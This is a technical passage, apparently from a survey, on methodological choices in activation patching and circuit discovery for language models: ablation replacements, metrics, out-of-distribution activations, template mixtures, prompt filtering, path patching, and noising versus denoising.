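| Mean over counterfactuals | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Matched counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation causes nine times as much loss as optimal ablation, so on Li and Janson's account most of the zero-ablation score is spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranks components more similarly to matched counterfactuals than the other methods do, and it doesn't need a matched prompt.

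The method also showed a clearer difference between layers on factual recall. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best group of five layers recovered 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

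In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit gave 62% less loss than mean ablation, 88% less than resampling and 32% less than matched counterfactuals. The comparison with counterfactuals is the most informative. Optimal ablation uses a constant fitted to minimise the loss, so it should beat an average or a random draw by construction, but a counterfactual replacement depends on the input and is not guaranteed to do worse.

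Optimal ablation does not fit the mediation formula, because there is no second input whose effect could pass through the component. It also cannot distinguish helpful components from harmful ones, because the loss measures distance from the full model's output. Disabling a negative name mover therefore raises the loss even though it makes the right answer more likely. The best constant for one component also depends on what else the researcher has disabled, so the method takes a lot of compute in searches that remove edges one at a time.

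In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues later compared three replacements using the same gradient-based method. They measured how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is a perfect score. For IOI in GPT-2 small, matched counterfactuals scored 0.03, the mean 0.29 and optimal ablation 0.30. But they acknowledge that the benchmark favours circuits found with matched counterfactuals, because it uses the same counterfactuals to disable everything outside the circuit. They also fitted the constants for optimal ablation in advance rather than together with the circuit.

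One of their tests avoids this bias. They trained a model to contain a known circuit for IOI, so they could check whether the circuit's edges received high scores. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. Mean ablation reached an AUROC of 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and matched counterfactuals 0.73. The gaps are small and come from one model, but they don't support the idea that matched counterfactuals are always the most accurate.

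### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

The metric decides which changes in the output count. Researchers mostly use the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The last compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

where P(t) and Q(t) are the clean and patched probabilities of token t. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

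Suppose a model chooses between only two names, with a clean logit difference of 4. Patching one head lowers the difference to 3 and patching another raises it to 5.

| Head patched | Effect on logit difference | Effect on probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful head | +1 | +0.029 | 0.012 |
| Harmful head | −1 | −0.011 | 0.007 |

The logit difference gives the heads equal and opposite effects. Probability makes the harmful head look much less important, because the right answer's probability is already 0.982 and can't rise much. KL divergence is positive for both, so it does not show which head helps.

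Zhang and Nanda had the same problem at probabilities near 0 in 2023, because they restored clean activations in a counterfactual run. The right answer's average probability in that run was 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Their threshold for detecting a negative head was a drop of 0.027, so they missed one of the two negative name movers, which caused a drop of 0.022. With three unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt, the probability started at 0.0005 and they missed both heads. When they measured the logit difference instead, they detected both heads in each case.

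They recommended the logit difference for another reason. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, patching it leaves the difference between two names unchanged, so it does not appear to be part of the mechanism that chooses between them. But the logit difference also stays the same if a patch lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 5 each, even though the model may now predict "the". KL divergence would detect this damage, but it also detects changes unrelated to the task.

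Later researchers have largely followed the recommendation. Mueller and colleagues adopted the logit difference for *MIB*, citing Zhang and Nanda's evidence, but warned that no metric is perfect and that the metric partly defines the task. They did not compare metrics, so their benchmark does not test the recommendation again.

The logit difference requires one right answer and one competitor. Greater-Than has many acceptable answers, so its metric adds up probabilities. Some behaviours have no obvious answers to compare. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. The researchers stated their metric and checked that it tracked anchoring in the model's behaviour before they looked for a circuit. This precaution is sensible for any new task, because a circuit found with the wrong metric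 can look just as convincing as one found with the right metric.

### Activations the model never produces

All of these methods can put the model into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that some such patch will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

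The proof covers patching part of a vector, but the same reasoning applies to patching a whole head, because the head's patched output mixes with clean activations that bypassed it.

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural state harmless for most claims if what makes it unnatural does not affect later layers. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, and this produces the expected answer. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that the model does not use on those inputs.

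They construct a small network in which this happens. A positive total output means class A, and one of its three hidden units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

from a four-number activation h. The sum inside is 0 for both natural examples of class A, and −1 and −2 for the two examples of class B, so the unit is always silent. The researcher now adds the average difference between the classes to the first example of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. The other two units stay silent, so the network switches to class A entirely because of a unit that no natural input activates. For the second example, the patch works through a unit that class A does use. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would count both as successes.

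A patch can also have an effect that appears only in another context. In an extended version of the network, the network predicts a third class, C, only when one unpatched context value exceeds 1. After the patch, a value of 0.75 is enough. Tests with lower values would not reveal the problem.

One practical way to check whether a patch's effect comes from general disruption is to compare the patch with a control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how the model Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer. Interventions at the position of interest and at the next position moved activations away from their natural values by similar amounts, but had very different effects on the stated confidence. General disruption cannot easily explain that difference, although a hidden pathway at the position of interest still could.

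Another approach is to flag activations that lie too far from the natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in standard deviations while allowing for correlations. It flags distances above 2, and labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the metric. Neither rule is convincing. In a 100-dimensional normal distribution, a typical natural point has a distance of about 10 by the library's formula, so the first rule would flag almost every natural point. The second rule labels any flagged patch with a substantial effect pernicious, but patching an important component should have a substantial effect.

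Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can identify misleading patches. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying the misleading successes. Those successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, so a distance filter would have removed the wrong cases. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

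Their alternative forces neurons later in the network back into the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. For full activation patches, the figure was zero for every model and task.

This is reassuring about ordinary patching, with two qualifications. The test detected 80–94% of misleading successes when the planted pathway drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. The full patches also replaced the entire residual stream at one token, which makes conflict between patched and unpatched activations less likely than when replacing one head's output.

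The results are more worrying for interventions that an optimiser has chosen. Liu and Chen trained a search to find directions in activation space that would change the model's answer. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways could drive neurons out of range, 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. Makelov and colleagues had earlier built an example in which patching a direction worked through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues had disputed how common such cases are in practice. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found possible cases only in Qwen2.5-7B, and only after excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search.

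Optimal ablation also uses an optimiser, though Liu and Chen did not test it. Its fitted constant could in principle preserve the model's output through a mechanism the model does not normally use, which would make a component look less important than it is. Li and Janson's proof does not rule this out, since it shows only that the loss is as low as possible.

### Matching the choice to the claim

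The best replacement depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A matched counterfactual with the logit difference suits a claim about how the model distinguishes two names or two verb forms, because the pair isolates that distinction. Optimal ablation is better for a claim about everything a component contributes to a task, because a matched pair leaves out whatever its prompts share. Mean ablation is an alternative if fitting a constant for every component takes too much compute. Zero ablation is hard to justify unless zero is a normal output for the component. Noise is a last resort for prompts with no suitable match.

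Some bad choices can be detected before ranking any components. Zhang and Nanda divide each effect by the total gap between the clean and counterfactual runs. If that gap is only 0.1 logits, an effect of 0.05 counts as 50% of the behaviour, though both numbers may be mostly noise. A small gap means the counterfactual does not remove the behaviour. An answer probability near 0 or 1 is also a warning sign, because the metric has little room to move in one direction.

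Other signs of disruption appear inside the model. The name movers split their attention, restoring the S-inhibition heads did not recover the behaviour, and a duplicate-token head had an effect with the wrong sign. All three results showed that noise had disrupted the heads as well as removing the cue. Checks like these need at least one component whose role is already known.

On a new task, a researcher can repeat the measurement with a second reasonable replacement and a second metric. If a head matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the model probably depends on the constant part of the head's output. If KL divergence is large but the logit difference barely changes, the patch has affected something other than the choice between the two answers, and the researcher can often identify it by checking which tokens gained probability.

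## Choosing which inputs to average over

After the replacement and the metric are fixed, μ still depends on D, the distribution of input pairs. For the standard tasks, D is a mixture of templates whose proportions researchers choose, often by writing a list of templates and sampling equally from each. These proportions can determine which components look important, even though nothing in the model fixes them.

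### How the mixture sets the ranking

Suppose a task has two templates. Edge A has an average effect of 2 in template 1 and 0 in template 2, while edge B has an average effect of 0.8 in both. If template 1 supplies a share p of the prompts, then

μ(A) = 2p and μ(B) = 0.8

Edge A outranks edge B only if template 1 supplies more than 40% of the prompts. If one researcher draws 30% of their prompts from template 1 and another draws 50%, they will rank the edges in opposite orders, though neither has made a mistake. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions won't resolve the disagreement. If template 1 supplied only 5% of the prompts, A would score 0.1 and most selection rules would drop it, even though it matters more than B on those prompts.

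The variance of A's effect splits into two parts, as it did for the feature that was active only on BABA prompts:

Var(A) = p(1 − p)(2 − 0)² + average variance within templates

If each template supplies half the prompts and A's effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each template, the variance is 1 between templates and 0.25 within them, so the choice of template accounts for 80% of the total. A's mean effect is 1, but few prompts have an effect near 1 because it is two standard deviations from either template's mean. If B has the same spread within templates, its total variance is 0.25 and its mean describes both templates well.

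Pooling can also combine separate mechanisms in one circuit without any sign in the result that this has happened. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* using two tasks with little in common. These were addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. They found circuits on each task alone and on an equal mix of the two, keeping the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each time. The table gives each circuit's *faithfulness*, which is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the full model's logit difference and 0 if it does no better than patching everything.

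| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's edges suggest that addition and entity binding don't share a single mechanism. Of these edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks, because the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task.

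### Circuits that follow the template

The templates of a single task could differ in the same way as addition and entity binding, and they are easier to mix by accident. To test this, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from each of the three standard tasks, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They scored edges with a gradient method based on conductance, and generally made the circuits large enough that their behaviour differed from the full model's by less than 20% on average. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the model's edges, did not meet that standard. In both models the circuits grouped by template, most clearly for the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small.

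This split may come from where the noun that controls the verb appears in the agreement templates, though Wu and colleagues do not test this. In six of the fifteen templates, such as "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so the model can read its number at the position where it predicts the verb. In the other nine, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to carry the number forward from an earlier word. Patching would then find different edges for the two groups, because the clean and counterfactual prompts differ only at the last position in the six templates and from an earlier position onwards in the other nine.

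Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits of these two example prompts. The circuits have 754 and 712 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13, which implies 164 shared edges. On the prompt about the parent, the full model gives the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. This difference is 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit and −0.22 with the circuit from the prompt about the senators. On the prompt about the senators, swapping circuits lowered the difference much less, from 0.35 in the full model to 0.26.

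They interpret the −0.22 as a circuit pushing the model the opposite way from the one intended, but a circuit that transmitted nothing would probably have a negative score too. Everything outside the circuit keeps its activation from the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so the model would still prefer the plural. Without the counterfactual prompt's own score for comparison, the result shows that the borrowed circuit failed, but not that it pushed the model the wrong way.

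Wu and colleagues also asked whether the circuits for different templates would merge in simpler models. They used sparse models, which other researchers had trained with most weights forced to zero. This training tends to produce smaller circuits. They tested the models on two Python tasks. When the task was to choose the quotation mark that closes a string, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a model with 3.7 million non-zero weights out of 110 million, and 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar test loss. On the other task, which contrasted "else" with "elif", both models averaged 0.39. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of non-zero weights fell, but so did overlap between different tasks, so the extra sharing could come from components that do several jobs rather than from merged mechanisms.

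The circuits are only partly separate. Each held about 5.2% of the edges, and two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.31 share almost half their edges. Two random circuits of that size would have an index of only 0.03.

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited. They add that steering a model through a known circuit is not guaranteed to work on wordings the researcher has not tried. The warning about steering is sound, but an unlimited number of templates does not imply an unlimited number of circuits. In their clearest case, thirty templates, two for each sentence pattern, fell into two groups. If new templates kept falling into those groups, two circuits would cover the task. Their proposal to define a task as the set of prompts that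 use the same circuit would not help, because it makes "one task, one circuit" true by definition.

### Same head, different signals

A list of edges can also miss differences between inputs. Franco and colleagues trace what causes each attention head to attend where it does, and record both the edges and the content of the signal on each one. In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 is a name mover whichever name comes first, but the signals that direct it differ sharply between the two orders.

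When the indirect object comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends from there to "Kelly". This can't work when the indirect object comes first, so the name mover then relies on more general cues about repeated and parallel structure.

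A language model wrote these descriptions from text that activates each signal, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. But the summed inputs to the head also have a negative cosine similarity in representative circuits for the two orders, which shows that the signals differ regardless of how they are described. An analyst who compared only the heads would have found the same name mover in both circuits and could have missed that it finds the name differently.

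### Different edges, same function

The opposite error is to infer that circuits use different mechanisms because their edges differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and sentence pattern fixed and varied only the frequency of the words. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training text of the Pythia models, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that draws from all four. They used five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three independent sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

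In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The differences in Jaccard index were small, from 0.013 to 0.032, but their confidence intervals excluded zero. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the models process rare and common words with partly separate components.

To test that interpretation, Makou and colleagues took the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges that only one condition had selected. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own, which suggests that they were not very specialised. In every model except the smallest, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared edges lacked. Only about 1% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three extractions for their band, so most of them probably reflect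 arbitrary choices between interchangeable routes. How stable circuits are under resampling and paraphrasing depends partly on how researchers select them.

The circuits are not fully interchangeable, however. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That explanation is consistent with a shared mechanism, but a circuit extracted from common words may still perform poorly on rare ones.

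They repeated the core tests on subject-verb agreement, using a fixed six-token pattern and varying how common the nouns were. Band-specific edges again helped the other bands almost as much, at 94–99%. In one of the five models, these edges had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 percentage points on their own band.

These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who found much larger differences when they changed the sentence pattern. With the pattern fixed, the lowest average overlap between circuits for different frequency bands was 0.37, whereas circuits for the two groups of agreement templates had almost no overlap. Noise in the per-prompt circuits can't easily explain the lack of overlap between groups, because circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Makou and colleagues changed the format in one test by removing the ten words in the middle of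 the copying prompt. In Pythia-160M, circuits for the long and short versions had a Jaccard index of 0.54, but the short version's circuit scored 80% on the long version, compared with 92% for the long version's own circuit. Removing filler words is a much smaller change than moving the subject to a different place in the sentence.

### Telling two mechanisms from two edge lists

Testing a circuit from one kind of prompt on another, called transfer, is more informative than measuring overlap. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks by changing their complexity, syntax or subject matter, such as by using three names instead of two in IOI. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, and counted a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the sampling noise.

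| Result for the pair | Number of pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The index barely distinguishes the three cases, so an overlap of about 0.5 could occur in any of them. The failures could be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth object.

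Failure in both directions is good evidence of different mechanisms, but it occurred in only 5% of pairs. Success in one direction is ambiguous, since the circuit that transfers may contain two mechanisms, like the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding. Even success in both directions doesn't prove there is a single mechanism, because two circuits could use the same edges to carry different signals, as in Franco and colleagues' name mover.

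Grouping subtasks by similarity score also requires a cut-off, and the number of "mechanisms" found can depend on it. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. He computed every edge's expected effect in Gemma-2-2b within each subtask, ranked the edges, and linked subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This gave roughly five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number. A cut-off of 0.4 gives a single family, and as the cut-off approaches 1, every subtask becomes its own family. The correlation also covers all of the model's more than 79,000 edges, so changes in the order of unimportant edges can lower it.

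Sun connects the families to behaviour. Swapping the two numbers changes accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, although addition gives the same answer either way. This suggests the model processes the two orders differently. But unequal accuracy could also come from one mechanism that works less well on some inputs, and Sun concedes that different edge scores may reflect the same algorithm.

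The most convincing evidence for two mechanisms is selective damage, where disabling one group of components harms behaviour on one kind of prompt but not another, and disabling a second group does the reverse. Makou and colleagues used this to check that their methods could detect two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and disabling MLPs damaged recall but not copying. The circuits they then found had a Jaccard index of 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

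Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They replaced the residual stream at the prediction position with its value from a prompt in a different frequency band, and in the four larger models the output matched the new prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But those results come from the layer where the swap worked best, which in most models was the last or close to it, when the model has already largely computed the answer. Two unrelated mechanisms would also pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same format.

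These results support scoring components separately for different sentence patterns, but they give much less reason to expect separate mechanisms for different words in the same pattern. For the agreement templates, testing each group's circuits on the other group would give better evidence of whether the mechanisms are separate than further measurements of overlap would.

### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

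Researchers often filter prompts by the model's performance. Rai and colleagues study a model only on tasks where it has reasonable accuracy. Franco and colleagues filter individual prompts and trace circuits only where the model predicts the correct name. Both choices make sense because a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it.

Filtering individual prompts changes the estimand, however. The average becomes

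μ(e | correct) = E[S(e, x, x′) | the model answers x correctly]

If a head has an average effect of 1.0 on the 80% of prompts that the model gets right and −0.5 on the rest, its μ is 0.7 before filtering and 1.0 after. The filtered mean measures only how the head contributes to correct answers, though a researcher may most want to understand its part in the errors. Filtering can also understate the effect of components that oppose the right answer, because it removes the prompts on which they were strong enough to cause an error.

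A filter can change the mixture of templates as well. In the example with edges A and B, suppose that template 1 supplies 30% of the prompts and the model answers 90% of them correctly, but only 45% of those from template 2. After filtering, template 1's share is

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 0.46

Even if filtering leaves the average effects within each template unchanged, A's overall mean rises from 0.60 to 0.92 and overtakes B's 0.8. Differences in accuracy can be just as large in practice. On the copying task, Makou and colleagues' smallest model answered 30% of prompts correctly in the rarest band and 67% in the most common band, so filtering would keep more than twice as many prompts from the most common band.

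A simple precaution is to report how many prompts from each template pass the filter, then weight the templates in their intended proportions when averaging. Computing μ both with and without the filter shows whether the conclusions depend on filtering.

### Lining up token positions

Averaging over prompts also requires deciding how to handle token positions. Most automatic methods give each edge one score for the whole prompt. According to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), this limits their ability to find mechanisms that work differently at different positions. For example, if an edge has an effect of +1.0 at the subject and −0.9 at the last token, adding the two gives 0.1 and makes the edge look unimportant.

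Separate scores for each position are easy to average when all the prompts have the same length. When lengths differ, the same position can hold words with different roles. The fifth word of "The keys on the cabinet" is "cabinet", but the fifth word of "The keys next to the cabinet" is the second "the", so an average over position 5 would combine scores for a noun and an article.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* solves this with a *schema*, a list of labelled spans that play the same role in every prompt. For agreement, the spans might be the subject, the words between the nouns, the second noun and the final token. The researcher averages effects across prompts within each span, even if the span's length varies. The paper uses language models to write and apply the schema, and reports a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than earlier methods achieved. A schema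 aligns one pair of prompts with another, but the clean and counterfactual prompts within a pair still need to match so that each patched activation has a counterpart.

Alignment also matters for the dispute over mechanisms. If two templates use the same edge at different positions, a circuit that ignores positions will count both as the same use, and will transfer between the templates more easily than it should. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They compared how each edge's importance was distributed over the positions where their prompts differ, and found only slightly more variation between frequency bands than between repeated samples. Their fixed prompt format helps, but the problem could be much larger for templates with different word orders.

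### Scoring templates separately

The practical rule is to estimate a mean for each template, μₖ(e), before combining them:

μ(e) = Σ wₖ μₖ(e)

The weights wₖ add up to 1 and specify the mixture the claim is about. One edge has a mean of 2 on A and 0 on B, while the other has a mean of 0.8 on both. These separate means show that the ranking changes when A's weight is 40%, which the pooled means alone would not reveal. If one edge has a higher signed mean than another in every template, it ranks higher under any choice of weights, so that choice can change the order of only the remaining pairs of edges. This does not always hold when edges are ranked by the absolute value of the pooled mean, because effects with opposite signs in different templates can cancel.

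When the separate means are similar, pooling loses little information. If an edge is strong in some templates and absent in others, the researcher can build a circuit for each group of templates and test it on the other groups. Holding out a few templates until the end gives some evidence of how well the circuits work on wordings that weren't used to find them.

Prompts from ordinary text have no template labels, so Rai and colleagues propose grouping them by their edge scores and finding a circuit for each group. They tested this on mixtures of known variants. For all seven pairs in which neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other, the method mostly separated the two variants. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random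 grouping. It can suggest where to look for a second mechanism, but transfer tests are still needed to confirm that one exists.

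## Measuring effects exactly by activation patching

Once the input pairs, the replacement and the metric are fixed, researchers can calculate every patching effect exactly by running the model. The amount of computation depends on the number of components and on whether they patch nodes or edges. They must also choose whether to put counterfactual activations into a clean run or clean activations into a counterfactual run, and the two directions can produce very different rankings of the same components.

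### Patching every node

The procedure for scoring all the nodes is short:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual input x′ and store every component's activation.
2. Run the model on the clean input x and record the metric.
3. For each component e, run the model on x again with the stored activation in place of e's own, and subtract the new metric from the clean one. The result is S(e, x, x′).
4. Repeat for every pair, then average each component's effects.

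Patching each of K components on each of n pairs takes n(K + 2) forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, so each pair takes 158 passes and 1,000 pairs take 158,000. A patched run can start from the stored clean stream at the patched layer, because nothing earlier changes. This saves about half the computation on average, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of components. Kramár and colleagues therefore used approximations for models such as Chinchilla, where scoring every neuron activation on a single pair would take billions of passes.

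### Patching every edge

To patch an edge, the researcher changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of its input alone. This is simple in a transformer because each component reads a sum. If z(r, x) is the stream that the receiver r reads in the clean run and s is the sender, the altered input is

z(r, x) − M(s, x) + M(s, x′)

The researcher gives this input to r and runs the rest of the model. If r is a head, the researcher can instead give the input to only its queries, keys or values. The change reaches later components only through r's output.

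Each edge needs its own run, so patching all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small takes 32,493 passes per pair, about 200 times as many as patching its nodes. For 1,000 pairs, that is about 32.5 million passes. If each run skips the layers before the receiver, it computes a little over a third of the model on average.

Few researchers do this much computation. Rai and colleagues patched edges directly only to check their gradient-based results, and only in GPT-2 small, with 200 examples per circuit instead of their usual 600. Even that comes to about 6.5 million passes per circuit. The check gave the same pattern of results as the gradient-based methods.

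The compute required rises quickly with model size. By the same count, GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 edges. ACDC tests edges one by one and discards those with little effect. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 graphics processor to find a circuit for one IOI prompt in that model, while gradient-based methods took less than ten seconds. Scoring edges separately at each token position increases the number of edges further. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, the graph for an average IOI prompt has about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and over 25 million in Llama-3-8B.

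### Path patching

Researchers who already have a hypothesis can test selected routes instead of all of them. Wang and colleagues developed path patching for this purpose while tracing the IOI circuit. Their method measures how much a sending head affects the output through a chosen receiver, which can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final stream:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and on the clean prompt, and store the activations from both.
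2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's counterfactual output, holding every other head at its clean output. Let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with that input at the receiver. Let everything else recompute, and read the logit difference.

For example, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that feed the induction heads' keys at the token after the subject's first appearance, and found the two previous-token heads. They ran the same search on the induction heads' queries and found nothing significant.

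Because the MLPs recompute in step 2, the measured effect includes routes from the sender through MLPs to the receiver. An edge patch excludes those routes. Two papers can therefore report different numbers for "the effect of head A on head B" without either being wrong.

Path patching can also distinguish mechanisms that look identical under whole-component patching. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such mechanisms. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Both components matter in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

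Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input appears four times, once for each path from input to output, so a researcher can label the copies:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

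To test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s output, the researcher puts the counterfactual input in x₃ and the clean input everywhere else. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

A real model has too many paths to score each one this way. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 attention heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 routes per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through all 12 layers, even without counting queries, keys and values separately.

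The method works best for testing a specific account. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried it on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the standard account, an earlier head copies information about the previous token, and the induction head uses it to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed. The researchers scored accounts on a scale where 0% means doing no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means reproducing the model's loss on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. Adding routes to it raised the score to 73.5%, partly because the heads used more than one preceding token and one of them also promoted words just because they had appeared before.

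### Noising and denoising

All the procedures so far use *noising*, in which the researcher runs the model on the clean input and inserts counterfactual activations. The name does not imply random noise. *Denoising* goes the other way, inserting clean activations into a run on the counterfactual input. The noising effect is the patching effect S. For a component e, the denoising effect is

Y(x′, M(e, x)) − Y(x′, M(e, x′))

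Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Kramár and colleagues regard both as valid measures of contribution. Zhang and Nanda used only denoising and left comparing it with noising to later work.

Logic gates show why the directions disagree. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input. The table shows A's effects for each of three ways the metric could combine their outputs.

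| Metric | Noising A | Denoising A | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |
| A + B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |

In the OR gate, noising A does nothing because B is still on, while denoising A alone switches the output on. In the AND gate, noising A switches the output off, but denoising A does nothing because B is still off. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds sums to Heimersheim and Nanda's two gates and proves that both methods recover every input to a sum, but only noising recovers every input to an AND gate and only denoising recovers every input to an OR gate. Since most automatic methods use noising, they are liable to miss redundant components.

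Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates and chains of dependent heads to AND gates, though heads rarely match a gate exactly because their outputs are graded. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. With random words as the counterfactual, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves the neuron without "Peace".

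Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already reflects what earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. A late component can therefore have a high denoising score even if earlier components did most of the computation.

### The difference is an interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the difference between the two directions for any single component. They call the denoising effect the *pure indirect effect*, or PIE, and define an interaction term, INT, from four runs. Writing M(x) for the component's activation on x,

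PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

INT = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′, M(x′))

When the two lines are added, the terms for the counterfactual prompt cancel. What remains is Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)), the noising effect, so

noising effect = PIE + INT

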